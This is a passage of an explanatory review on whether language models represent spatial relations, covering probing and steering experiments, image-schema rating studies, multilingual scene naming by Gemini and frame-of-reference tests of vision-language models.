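For combined relations, the result depends heavily on whether the researchers first simplify the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the researchers keep only the first few. The table gives the results at layer 24, with the average for random vectors below them.

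| | All 3,072 dimensions | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between a combined relation and the sum of its parts | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Angle between them | 67° | 6° |
| Average cosine between random vectors, ignoring its sign | 0.014 | 0.50 (in three dimensions) |

If the vectors for *above* and *right* were perpendicular and equally long, their sum would lie at 45 degrees to each. A model that ignored *right* and represented "above and right" as "above" would therefore be wrong by 45 degrees. The error in the full space is larger than this, at 67 degrees. After PCA it is only 6 degrees, so both parts must contribute within the reduced space.

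Tehenan and colleagues also tested three-dimensional arrangements, where the angles after PCA ranged from 4 to 34 degrees. For a relation with three perpendicular parts, such as above, right and in front, ignoring one part gives an error of 35 degrees, so the 34-degree result is weak evidence of addition.

### Why projection improves the match

PCA can raise a cosine from 0.40 to nearly 1 by removing directions in which the vectors differ. Suppose the sum of *above* and *right* is (1, 1, 1.73, 0) and the vector for the combined relation is (1, 1, 0, 1.73). Their dot product is 2 and each has a squared length of 5, so their cosine is 2/5, or 0.40. Dropping the last two numbers discards three-fifths of each vector's squared length and leaves both vectors as (1, 1), with a cosine of 1.

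Discarding this part would be reasonable if it were noise. Probes trained on few sentences pick up accidental patterns, which differ from one probe to the next and lower the cosine between them. But the discarded part might also contain something real, such as a representation of "above and right" that is not built from those for "above" and "right". Training the probes twice, on different objects, would help to distinguish the two cases, because only real content would recur in both runs.

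Having fewer dimensions also makes any two vectors look more alike. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the distribution of the angle θ between two random vectors in *p* dimensions. Its density is

h(θ) = c (sin θ)<sup>p−2</sup>

where c is the constant that makes the total probability 1. From this we can calculate that the average cosine, ignoring its sign, is 2c/(p − 1). In three dimensions c is 1/2, so the average is 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions c is about 22, and the average is about 0.014. Random vectors in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

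By this standard, the raw cosine of 0.40 is about 28 times the random average, while the 0.99 is only twice the average for three dimensions. An angle of 6 degrees is still unlikely to be luck, since two random vectors in three dimensions are that close only about 0.3% of the time. They are within 34 degrees about 9% of the time. However, Tehenan and colleagues fitted the PCA to the probe vectors, so they chose the dimensions after seeing the vectors they wanted to compare. The odds for random vectors don't account for that.

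The figure of 0.014 is also only a reference point, because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of activations in a range of models. For the six models they present as representative, the average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99. Much of this similarity may come from a component that all of a model's activations share, and subtracting the average activation can remove it.

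Other vectors inside a model are closer to the ideal of evenly spread random vectors. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to an activation. A cosine of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero for evenly spread random vectors, but it was only about three when they accounted for the actual distribution of each layer's output. If the cosines between probe vectors in the smaller Llama also had twice the ideal standard deviation, a cosine of 0.40 would still be about 11 standard deviations from zero. The raw result therefore probably reflects a weak relationship between a combined relation and its parts.

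Holmström and colleagues also found that the main components can leave out important information. In several of the models, two components accounted for 98% of the variation in activations at the layer where languages overlapped most. Information about a text's language lay largely in the remaining components. They ran PCA on activations rather than probe vectors, but their result shows why researchers should not assume that what PCA discards is noise.

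A random control is the best way to tell how much of a neat pattern comes from the method. Earlier researchers rescaled a model's vector space so that it varied equally in every direction. They found that the vectors for categories such as kinds of animal then formed regular shapes, with certain related concepts at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with nonsense categories made up of randomly chosen objects and finds the same shapes, which also appear when random vectors replace the trained ones. Tehenan and colleagues report no control with an untrained model or random directions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.99 they could have obtained without any spatial structure.

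### The words in the sentence

The probe for a combined relation could perfectly match the sum of the probes for its parts even if the model had not computed where the objects were. A sentence that says one object is *above and to the right of* another contains the words *above* and *right*. If the model's activations carry some information about each word, as they do even in untrained networks, the activation for this sentence will carry information about both, and a probe trained on it would resemble the sum of the probes for the two words.

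A better test would describe the same arrangement in different words. *The plate is below and to the left of the cup* puts the cup above and to the right of the plate, but uses the words "below" and "left". Another sentence could place the cup at half past one on a clock centred on the plate. If the activation for the cup still pointed towards "above and right", the words alone could not explain it.

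Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model to test whether it uses the directions they found, and reported the effects for each relation separately. However, steering with the vector for *above* could simply make the model behave as if it had read the word *above*.

Left and right depend on a relative or an intrinsic frame of reference, and speakers of some languages hardly use them to describe where objects are, preferring fixed bearings such as north. A clear left-right axis in a model trained largely on English may therefore reflect how English speakers describe scenes. The axis could not be a universal primitive in the sense of a distinction that every language draws on, but a model could still use it as a coordinate for spatial operations.

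### The polar probe

Tehenan and colleagues looked for one vector per relation, whereas the polar probe is used to examine how the representations of particular objects are arranged. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues designed the probe to recover grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In 2026, Diego-Simón and colleagues applied it to spatial layouts and the four other kinds of structure described earlier.

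Suppose a model reads that a ball is to the left of a plane and below a shirt. The probe works as follows:

1. It multiplies the activation for each object by a matrix, B, which the researchers train. The result is a shorter list of numbers, usually 512, which gives the object a position in what they call the probe space.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of objects, which should be smallest for objects that the description links directly.
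3. It subtracts one object's position from another's and compares the direction of the difference with a prototype vector for each type of relation. There is one prototype for left-right and one for up-down.

In an ideal layout, the ball is at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). The ball is 1 unit from each of the other objects. The plane and the shirt are two links apart, but 1.41 units apart in a straight line. These two numbers don't have to match, because the training rewards only getting distances in the right order.

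The polar probe tests whether a single direction for "right of" works for many different pairs of objects. A model could easily fail this test if it stored "ball left of plane" as a fact of its own, unrelated to "shirt left of coin". The probe cannot test either of the equations that Tehenan and colleagues tested, because both are true of any set of points. The difference between the plane and the ball is always the reverse of the difference between the ball and the plane, and differences always add up. For example, going from the shirt down to the ball and then right to the plane gives (0, −1) + (1, 0) = (1, −1), which is the difference between the shirt and the plane.

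Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 30 layouts, with 20 descriptions of each, and tested it on 50 new layouts. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did best in the middle layers, around layers 12 to 15. In OLMo-7B, an open model with copies available from different stages of training, scores rose gradually as training went on. Scores also rose with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Untrained Pythia models stayed near chance at every size.

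### Whether the polar probe avoids the same problems

The polar probe also reduces the number of dimensions, but its results are harder to attribute to the reduction. The researchers fit B to one set of layouts and test it on another, and the same procedure finds almost nothing in an untrained model. About 32 dimensions give most of the accuracy, and random vectors in that many dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.14.

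Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained only the prototypes, with B fixed so that it leaves the activations unchanged. The probe still identified the type of spatial relation well, but its distances were close to chance. The left-right and up-down directions are therefore visible in the full activation space, whereas the distances appear only after a trained projection. This result is better evidence for spatial directions than the 0.99 from PCA.

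The design also partly addresses the word problem. Every object in a layout follows the same description, which usually contains several relation words, so the presence of *left* and *below* in the text does not reveal which objects they connect. Because the order of the objects varied, one description might say that the ball is to the left of the plane, and another that the plane is to the right of the ball. To identify the relation in both, the probe has to find information that the model has attached to the correct objects.

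The vertical relations were originally worded *on top of* and *below*, and the new wordings were *over* and *underneath*. *On top of* usually implies contact and support, while *over* does not. Accuracy fell only modestly with the new wordings, so the vertical direction probably does not depend on contact or support. However, the published scores combine the vertical and horizontal relations, and the layouts are on an abstract grid where nothing rests on anything else.

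A model could correctly link the ball and the plane with a label that means "left of" without using geometry to work out where they are, and the probe would still find a direction for the label. The results on social interactions, where a farmer might help a pilot who follows a teacher, make this a serious possibility. The probe recovered these relations in the same way, with one direction for helping and one for following, although neither is spatial. The model may have a general method for recording who or what is related to what, and also use it for left and above.

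One result does suggest something more specific to space. The directions for most of the five kinds of structure lay in different parts of the activation space, but the directions for spatial layouts clearly overlapped with those for the order of numbers, as in "*x* is greater than *z*". A shared system for ordering things along a line would explain this. But English speakers also call numbers high and low, so the overlap might come from usage. Testing the model in a language whose speakers describe numbers differently could help separate the two explanations.

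The prompts may also have encouraged the model to build a layout, because they described the scene as a regular square grid and instructed the model to infer the coordinates of every object. When the researchers removed this introduction, the scores fell only modestly, so the model builds much of the layout without the instruction. The scores also fell as the number of objects increased. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) had found comparable limits when using the method on grammar, with probes becoming less accurate for words that were further apart or more deeply embedded in a sentence.

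### Natural sentences in four languages

All of these descriptions were short and repetitive, so Diego-Simón and colleagues used a language model to write more varied and natural descriptions of spatial layouts in English, French, Spanish and Italian. They applied the probe trained on the controlled sentences to this new text without retraining it. Its score was much higher than chance and than the score from the same test on an untrained model.

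If Llama 3.1 8B had entirely separate mechanisms for each language, the probe should have failed outside the language it was trained on. The result therefore suggests that the model uses some of the same directions for all four languages. It cannot show whether these directions are common components, inherited structure or an average dominated by English, because the four languages express these relations in almost the same way. English *to the left of*, French *à gauche de*, Spanish *a la izquierda de* and Italian *a sinistra di* describe much the same scenes, so an average of the four would look like any one of them.

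Speakers of these languages also usually describe scenes from the viewer's perspective, so the test does not address the problem with left and right. A stronger test would need a language whose speakers rarely use "left" and "right" to say where objects are. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) extends spatial probing to Chinese and Arabic, which are at least less closely related to English.

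### Moving an object in the model

Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for effects on the model's behaviour in two ways. First, they gave the model 500 structures of each kind and asked about a relation in each one, such as which variable is immediately greater than *y*. They then compared the probe's errors with the score the model gave the correct answer. The model tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe was worse at identifying the types of relation, but not when the probe made larger errors in distance. This suggests that the directions matter more to the model's answers than the distances do, though descriptions that are hard for both the model and the probe would also produce a correlation.

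Second, they changed the activations directly. They converted the prototype for a relation back into a vector **v** in the model's activation space and added it to the activation **h** of the correct answer:

**h** → **h** + αs**v**

Here α is the strength of the change, and s is either 1 or −1. In the middle layers, adding the vector made the correct answer more likely and subtracting it made that answer less likely. This rules out the explanation that the changes merely disrupted the model. Both changes are the same size, so disruption alone should have lowered the probability of the correct answer in both cases.

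The direction therefore affects the answer, but this does not show that the model treats the change as a movement in space. If adding the vector for "right of" moves an object to the right, the model's answers to other questions should change too. Suppose the plane is to the right of the ball, and a researcher moves the shirt from above the ball to the right of the plane. The model's answers should then place the shirt to the right of both objects, the plane to the left of the shirt, and nothing above the ball. If only the answer to the original question changes, the vector is more likely to be a label that links two objects than a position on a map.

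## Image-schema ratings and scene naming

Probing and intervention require access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the largest models do not release. Researchers can still compare those models' answers with people's. One study had models rate phrases for proposed primitives, such as support and verticality. Another had a model name the TRPS drawings and other scenes in 23 languages, which do not all group the scenes the same way.

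### Rating phrases for image schemas

Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, repeated three experiments that earlier researchers had run on students at American universities. In 1994, Raymond Gibbs and colleagues gave 27 students 32 phrases containing *stand*, such as *stand at attention* and *the clock stands on the mantle*. The students read short definitions of five image schemas (verticality, balance, resistance, linkage, and centre and periphery) and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each phrase was related to each schema. The researchers also collected ratings for the same phrases with a synonym in place of *stand*, so that *stand the test of time* became *pass the test of time*.

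In 2001, Dinara Beitel and colleagues used the same method with 24 students and phrases containing *on*. Some phrases describe physical scenes, such as *the vase is on the table* and *the fly is on the ceiling*, and others do not, such as *Jeff is on time*. The schemas were support, pressure, constraint, covering and visibility.

The third experiment, by Daniel Richardson and colleagues, also dates from 2001. They gave 173 students a list of 30 verbs, such as *lifted*, *pushed* and *respected*. For each verb, the students chose one of four drawings, each showing a circle and a square with an arrow pointing up, down, left or right.

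Wicke and Wachowiak tested two sizes of Llama 2, a base version of GPT-3, a version of GPT-3.5 trained to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each model rated one phrase for one schema at a time, because the models often repeated the same answer when given a whole list. To avoid tuning the prompts towards human-like answers, Wicke and Wachowiak chose the wording that most reliably produced a number from 1 to 7.

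The table shows the rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) between the models' ratings and the students'. It leaves out the base version of GPT-3, which answered 4 to nearly everything.

| Ratings | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with *stand*, average of five schemas | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Phrases with a synonym of *stand*, average of five schemas | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
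| Phrases with *on*, average of five schemas | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Verticality, phrases with *stand* | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Support, phrases with *on* | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Pressure, phrases with *on* | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed moderately well with the students, and Llama 2 agreed less. The synonyms made little difference to GPT-4's average, so its ratings do not depend mainly on the word *stand*. But they could still depend on other words, since *he stands six-foot nine* and *he measures six-foot nine* both mention a height, which is a good clue to verticality. The study has no baseline from word vectors or co-occurrence counts, so we cannot tell how much of the agreement such clues alone would produce. In the colour study, a simple word-vector model did almost as well as the largest BERT.

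The two GPT models also did well on different schemas, with GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5 at support and much worse at pressure. This would be surprising if both models had learned the same schemas and based their ratings on them, though correlations from so few phrases are imprecise.

### Extreme ratings and textbook knowledge

The models gave more extreme ratings than people did. GPT-4 gave *the barometer stands at 30 inches* a 1 for verticality, while the students averaged 4.71. It also gave the clock on the mantle a 1 for balance, where the students averaged 4.46. Llama 2 mostly answered 4 or 7.

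The procedure may explain some of this, because the students could compare all the phrases, whereas the models saw only one at a time. When Wicke and Wachowiak gave GPT-4 the clock phrase together with *stand in awe*, its balance rating for the clock phrase rose from 1 to 4, while its rating for *stand in awe* stayed at 2. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the schema.

A high correlation is also weak evidence that a model has the schema, because the prompts named and defined each schema. A model could compare the phrase with the definition without using the schema to understand the phrase. GPT-4 can also explain the theory. *Large Language Models for Virtual Human Gesture Selection* (2025) quotes GPT-4's textbook definition of image schemas and its list of examples, which includes container, path and force. The original experiments may have been in the training data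 too. Wicke and Wachowiak think the models are unlikely to have learned the results from the format in which the papers present them, but accept that this is hard to prove.

The human ratings have a similar weakness, since the students also read definitions. Cognitive linguists rely on other evidence, including experiments on infants, to argue that people have image schemas, but no comparable evidence exists for these models.

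### Verbs and arrows

Text-only models cannot take Richardson and colleagues' drawings as input, so Wicke and Wachowiak gave them either the words *up*, *down*, *left* and *right* or four arrow characters as options. The models were usually biased toward the first option. To cancel out this bias, the researchers presented each verb's options in all 24 possible orders.

At first they compared the four directions separately, and the correlations with people were weaker. They then grouped up with down and left with right, and compared whether people and models chose a vertical or horizontal direction for each verb. When the directions were given as words, the correlations for vertical choices were between 0.54 and 0.72. With arrows, GPT-4 reached 0.83, but the base version of GPT-3 scored only 0.16 because it chose the up arrow for most verbs.

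The grouping makes sense because the circle in the drawings stands for whoever acts and the square for whoever is acted on. An arrow pointing right can therefore mean "towards the square", which the word *right* does not mean by itself. However, the researchers chose the grouping after seeing the separate results, so the higher figures are less convincing than if they had planned it. With arrows, GPT-4's correlations for the separate directions were 0.70 for up, 0.69 for right, 0.49 for down and 0.18 for left. The list also includes verbs such as *lifted* and *sank*, which describe vertical movement, so a model can classify them correctly just by knowing what they mean.

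The models that could see the drawings did worse. GPT-4's vision version had a correlation of 0.56 for the vertical choices. Two versions of IDEFICS, an open model with 80 billion weights, had correlations of about zero, and one of them always chose the drawing with the left arrow. Wicke and Wachowiak attribute this to training on natural images, which are very different from abstract line drawings. The result therefore probably reflects how well the models read diagrams, and it does not show that training on pictures weakens a model's knowledge of space.

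### Later studies of schema ratings

All of these models are now several generations old. Wicke and Wachowiak planned to test new phrases and other languages, but no one appears to have repeated the three experiments on recent models. The nearest later study, *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025), tested how verbs that describe a way of moving affect the emotional tone of phrases about time. The model's results led to very similar conclusions to the human participants' results. The paper treats this as evidence of how much information language contains, wherever that information originally came from. This interpretation fits the idea that models learn averages of language at least as well as the idea that they learn spatial primitives.

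Newer models would probably do better, but the level of agreement might still depend on the prompt. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) found that prompts mattered for a different effect, in which a verb influences whom people expect a story to mention next. Every model tested showed the effect with at least one type of prompt, but its strength and consistency varied between prompts and models.

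Some researchers already use language models to label schemas. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting metaphorical verbs into spatial motion, force, balance or other. Annotators then judge whether a reasonable reader would accept the labels. This standard is easier to meet than matching people's independent ratings, because a reader might accept several labels for the same verb.

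### Classifying schemas in five languages

Before the rating study, Wachowiak and Gromann trained a model to recognise schemas across languages (*Systematic Analysis of Image Schemas in Natural Language*, 2022). They used XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model from the translation study, and 1,949 phrases and sentences that linguists had collected as examples of eight schemas. One example of containment was *Who put that idea in your head?* About four-fifths of the examples were in English and the rest in German. They trained the model on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with four other random splits.

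The average accuracy was 68.6% in English and 79.8% in German. Always answering "containment" would have scored 31.0% on the two languages together. The trained model also classified sentences in three languages with no labelled examples in its training data, with 63.2% accuracy in Mandarin, 61.2% in Russian and 56.6% in French. Each of these three tests had 35 to 55 sentences, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

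The model did better in German than in English, even though English had almost four times as many examples. The mix of schemas probably explains part of the gap. The model was best at recognising containment, verticality and SOURCE-PATH-GOAL, the schema of moving from a start to a destination. These three schemas make up 82% of the German examples but only 69% of the English ones. Force, which the model often confused with SOURCE-PATH-GOAL, accounts for 18% of the English examples and 6% of the German ones.

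The results in Mandarin, Russian and French suggest that XLM-RoBERTa represents some of the relevant meanings similarly across languages. If its representations were entirely separate for each language, training on English and German would not have helped. However, the model could be sharing representations of individual words rather than schemas. A model that learned to associate English *above* with verticality could apply this to the Russian word for "above" without a more general notion of up and down.

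Wachowiak and Gromann checked which words mattered using LIME, a method that removes words from a sentence and measures how the model's prediction changes. The strongest indicators of verticality were sensible, but those of containment included *white*, which occurs in two containment examples, and *answer*, which occurs in none. The model also classified four examples of the scale schema as verticality, including one about a man who is head and shoulders *above* everyone in his industry. That last error may be a fault in the labels, since the phrase expresses both schemas and the data allowed only one.

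The training procedure also limits what the results show about the original model. Wachowiak and Gromann trained all of XLM-RoBERTa's weights on the task, whereas a linear probe would have left the model unchanged. The classifier may therefore have learned some of the categories from the labelled examples, and the study has no control task to measure this. The study also can't show whether the model distinguishes containment from support, because the data had no examples of support. Wachowiak, Gromann and Xu (2022) studied the support schema separately, by searching texts about COVID-19 for metaphors of support.

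### Naming scenes in 23 languages

Unlike ratings and classifiers, scene naming does not require a researcher's list of schemas, and a model's answers can show whether it follows the categories of each language. The labels for Li and colleagues' map of scenes, which ran from *on* to *in*, came from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that led a standard multilingual benchmark in January 2026.

The 220 scenes were the 71 TRPS drawings, 44 scenes from Landau and her colleagues, 63 from an earlier comparison of English and Mandarin, and 42 new ones. Gemini received a file with one scene per page, labeled with the names of the two objects, for example a cup as the focal object and a table as the background object. The prompt listed an English spatial term for every scene and included instructions to respond as a native speaker of the target language, give a single spatial term for each scene, and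 not translate the English terms.

The researchers compared the labels for the TRPS drawings with the two sets of human answers mentioned earlier, which cover seven languages with many speakers each and 21 languages with one speaker each. For the seven languages, they used a binary score, which is 1 if the label matches any speaker's term, and a graded score, which is the share of speakers who used that term. For example, if 7 of 13 speakers use one term for a drawing, 5 use another and 1 uses a third, Gemini would get a binary score of 1 and a graded score of 1/13, or 0.08, for giving the rarest term. The highest possible graded score for this drawing is 7/13, or 0.54.

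Li and colleagues then removed all the pictures and ran the test again.

| Score | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at least one speaker (seven languages) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Proportion of speakers with the same answer (seven languages) | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Matched the only speaker (21 languages) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The pictures made almost no difference to Gemini's scores, so the scores are not evidence that it infers spatial relations from images. Without the pictures, only other information in the prompt could have indicated whether the cup was on the table or under it.

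Some of that information was in the names of the objects. People usually put cups on tables and fish in bowls, and many of the drawings show objects in their usual places. A model that has learned which spatial words occur with *cup* and *table* can give the right answer without representing support. The same problem arose with *kkita* and rings.

The other clue was the English term. Li and colleagues describe the test without pictures as otherwise almost identical to the original, so the prompt seems to have kept the English list. If it did, Gemini still had an English speaker's description of the cup as *on* the table. In that case, the pictures had little to add, and removing them doesn't show how well Gemini would have done from the object names alone.

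For English itself, the researchers gave Gemini a list of Chinese terms instead. Gemini had produced those terms in an earlier step, when it was given the English list. Its English score may therefore partly measure how accurately the labels can be translated into Chinese and back.

### How far translation could go

Machine translation alone can reproduce some of the differences between languages. In *Typology of topological relations using machine translation*, Meewis, Fourtassi and Dautriche (2023) machine-translated English descriptions of the 71 TRPS drawings into other languages and extracted the spatial terms automatically. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting data cover 73 languages. Meewis and colleagues judged most of the translations accurate and found meaningful patterns in how the languages grouped the scenes, although the term extraction had limitations.

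A translation system can use the nouns alone to choose Dutch *aan* for *the picture is on the wall* and *op* for a cup on a table, without analysing the scene. Gemini could have used the same information. Meewis and colleagues' results show that a researcher can obtain plausible categories for many languages from English sentences, but they do not show how much Gemini relied on translation.

Fernandes, Souza and colleagues (2024) translated 145 English sentences into Portuguese with Google Translate and DeepL. Both systems did well overall but had difficulty with some specific spatial meanings.

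A better test would run Gemini with and without the English list, and with and without the pictures, on scenes where the objects' names are misleading. Li and colleagues included some suitable scenes among their 42 new ones, such as a fish outside its bowl. They collected answers to these scenes from 10 Chinese speakers and 7 English speakers, but they do not report how well Gemini's labels matched those answers.

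### General terms in Korean and Spanish

Gemini's score for matching at least one speaker was above 0.9 in all seven languages except Korean. For 15 of the 71 drawings, Gemini answered with the bare locative marker *-e* (roughly "at"), which none of the Korean speakers had given by itself. These answers alone limit the Korean score to 56/71, or 0.79. Speakers often used verbs instead, such as a form of *kkita* for the ring on a finger or a verb meaning "hanging" for a telephone on a wall.

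In Spanish, Gemini answered *en* for 41 of the 71 drawings. *En* can mean "in", "on" or "at", and it is not wrong for a cup on a table. But Spanish speakers often gave more specific terms, such as *sobre* ("on") for the cup and *adentro* ("inside") for a fish in a bowl. The binary score doesn't capture this difference. It was above 0.9, so at most seven Spanish answers matched no speaker's, and at least 34 of the 41 *en* answers matched some speaker's. The difference shows up in the graded score, which was further below its maximum in Spanish than in English, Chinese, French or Japanese.

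One explanation is that Gemini tends to use common, general terms that are acceptable in many contexts. Another is that the English labels influenced its answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using English as the reference language introduces a bias, although they expected Gemini to be most proficient in English.

The Spanish answers fit the first explanation better. If Gemini had copied the English categories, it should have given different Spanish terms for scenes labelled *in* and *on*. Spanish has words that would preserve the distinction, but Gemini often gave *en* for both. The bare Korean marker also does not distinguish containment from support. These answers therefore do not look like the output of a language average dominated by English.

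English could still have affected the form of the answers. The English examples in the prompt were mostly short prepositions, and the instructions asked for a single spatial term instead of a sentence. A Korean marker such as *-e* resembles a preposition more closely than a verb such as *kkita*. Gemini might have used the verb if the researchers had asked in Korean where the ring was. Removing the examples but still asking for a single term would show how much each affected the answers.

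Dutch could provide a clearer test of English influence because it distinguishes *op* from *aan*. Gemini's graded score was further from its maximum in Dutch as well, but Li and colleagues do not report which scenes caused this. If Gemini often gave *op* where speakers gave *aan*, that would be the kind of error expected from an average dominated by English.

There is also evidence that Gemini's labels reflect some real differences between languages. Li and colleagues measured how differently two languages group the scenes, first using Gemini's labels and then using human ones. For each of 16 languages, they compared the Gemini-based and human-based distances to its nearest neighbour among the languages with many speakers in the data. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.83). If Gemini had imposed English categories on every language, its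 distances would have been small and would have predicted the human ones poorly.

The result is imprecise, partly because the human data came from only one speaker per language. The study also covers only languages with a lot of written text. Levinson and Meira used the TRPS drawings to compare nine languages. Google Translate does not support four of them, and Gemini may have seen very little text in those four. Testing Gemini in them would be a harder test of whether it can use a language's own spatial categories.

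### What matching answers leave open

A program could store the students' average rating for every phrase and one speaker's term for every drawing. Its ratings would correlate perfectly with the students' averages, and its terms would always match at least one speaker, but it would not need any representation of containment or support. Agreement with people therefore does not reveal how a model produces its answers, although language models do more than look up stored ones.

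Any of the four outcomes could therefore produce matching answers. Even a model with a language average could give each language's usual terms if it adjusted for the target language when choosing a word. Gemini's answers in Spanish and Korean count against it applying English categories in every language, but they do not show its internal layout.

Researchers could use an open model to test whether the ratings and the scene names depend on the same representation. They would find a direction for support in the model's activations, remove it, and repeat the rating and naming tests. If the model uses the direction both to understand phrases and to choose spatial words, its support rating for *the vase is on the table* should fall, and it should make more mistakes when naming scenes such as a cup on a table. If only the ratings change, the direction probably carries knowledge about support that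 the model does not need to describe a scene.

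## Frames of reference and demonstratives across languages

Few of the TRPS drawings elicit words such as *left* and *behind*, but these words help compare the hypotheses because speakers of two languages can look at the same pair of objects and disagree about which one is in front. A model that averages over languages should then give the wrong answer in one of the two languages.

### Turning people round

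Tzeltal speakers in Tenejapa, in southern Mexico, hardly use "left" and "right" to say where things are. They use words for uphill and downhill, which refer to fixed directions even on a flat table. In the 1990s, Stephen Levinson and Penelope Brown tested whether Tzeltal speakers also remember scenes this way. Each participant memorised a row of toy animals on one table, turned round to face a second table, and rebuilt the row there.

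Suppose the animals face the participant's right, which is also north. After the participant turns 180 degrees, north is on their left. Someone who remembers the animals facing right will now point them south, and someone who remembers them facing north will point them left. Most Dutch speakers kept the left-right direction, and most Tzeltal speakers kept the fixed bearing. Levinson concluded that the frame of reference people use in speech also shapes how they remember scenes.

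Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that the surroundings could explain the difference. They repeated the task with American students and found that their answers depended on which landmarks they could see. Because the students all spoke English, language could not explain the variation in their answers. Levinson and colleagues replied that a landmark on the table had let the students use an intrinsic frame, by remembering which way the animals faced relative to the landmark, and that Li and Gleitman had mistaken this for an absolute frame.

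In 2011, Peggy Li and colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers problems with only one correct answer. The speakers easily solved problems that required remembering positions relative to their own bodies, and generally did better on these than on problems that required fixed bearings. In the original task, "the same" row could mean the same relative to the body or the same by fixed bearings, so participants may have relied on how people around them usually talk. Language therefore seems to affect which frame people choose when either would work, without preventing them from using the other.

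In 2006, Daniel Haun and colleagues reported an experiment that looked for a spatial preference that comes before language. Participants saw something hidden at one table and searched for a matching hiding place at another. Great apes and German four-year-olds did better when the hiding place kept its position relative to the surroundings rather than to their bodies. Older Dutch children and adults preferred the body-based rule, while speakers of Haiǁom, a Namibian language, preferred the surroundings-based one. Haun and colleagues concluded that humans inherit a bias towards using the surroundings, which language and culture can override. If they are right, the left-right axis in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is unlikely to reflect an innate human preference.

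### Three ways to give a ball a front

Unlike a car, a ball has no front of its own, so a speaker using a relative frame has to assign it directions to say what is in front of it. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three conventions for doing this.

Suppose an observer is looking at a blue ball. In the observer's coordinates, forwards is (0, 1) and right is (1, 0). The translated convention gives the ball the same directions, as if it were a person ahead of the observer in a queue. The rotated convention turns these directions by 180 degrees, as if the ball were a person facing the observer. The reflected convention reverses only front and back, as in a mirror.

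| Convention | Example | Ball's front | Ball's right | A red ball nearer the observer is | A red ball on the observer's right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Hausa | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | behind the blue ball | to its right |
| Rotated | Tamil | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | in front of the blue ball | to its left |
| Reflected | English | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | in front of the blue ball | to its right |

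English speakers disagree with Hausa speakers only about front and back, and with Tamil speakers only about left and right. These conventions are preferences rather than strict rules. Hausa speakers can also use the English convention, though they do so less often and may find it confusing.

### The COMFORT test

Lee and colleagues designed a test called COMFORT to find out which convention vision-language models follow. These models take images and text as input. In one set of computer-generated images, a red ball moves around a blue ball in steps of 10 degrees. The model answers questions such as whether the red ball is in front of the blue ball from the camera's viewpoint. In a second set, a basketball is near an object that has a front, such as a car or a dog, and a woman sees the scene from another angle.

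Language models tend to answer yes too often, so the researchers did not rely on the answers alone. They took the probability that the model gave to "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They then compared it with the value that each convention predicts,

λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

where θ is the angle between the red ball and the direction named in the question. The prediction is 1 when the ball is exactly in that direction, 0.5 when it is at right angles and 0 when it is on the opposite side. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's values and the predicted ones, which the researchers multiplied by 100.

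A model that followed the English convention perfectly would have an error of 0 under that convention. Its error under the Hausa convention would be about 71 for *in front of* and *behind* but 0 for *left* and *right*, averaging about 35. Random answers had an average error of 46.3.

When asked in English, six of the nine models gave answers that clearly fit the reflected convention best. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, had an error of 27.4 for the reflected convention, 49.7 for the translated and 55.5 for the rotated. The other three models' answers did not clearly fit any one convention best, and these models also often failed to identify which objects were in the images.

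The same six models used the camera's viewpoint for objects with fronts when the question did not specify one. When the question specified the woman's viewpoint or the object's own, all nine models scored close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, found a similar default in a simulated robot that used Qwen 2.5-VL, a small open model. When a sofa faced the robot, the robot failed in all ten attempts to find an object on the sofa's own right, but it succeeded in nine out of ten when the instruction specified the robot's viewpoint.

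Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using questions translated from English by Google's translation service. The questions did not specify a viewpoint, and the images showed only the four main positions. The table gives the errors for three of the languages.

| Convention | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected (usual in English) | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Rotated (usual in Tamil) | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
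| Translated (usual in Hausa) | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
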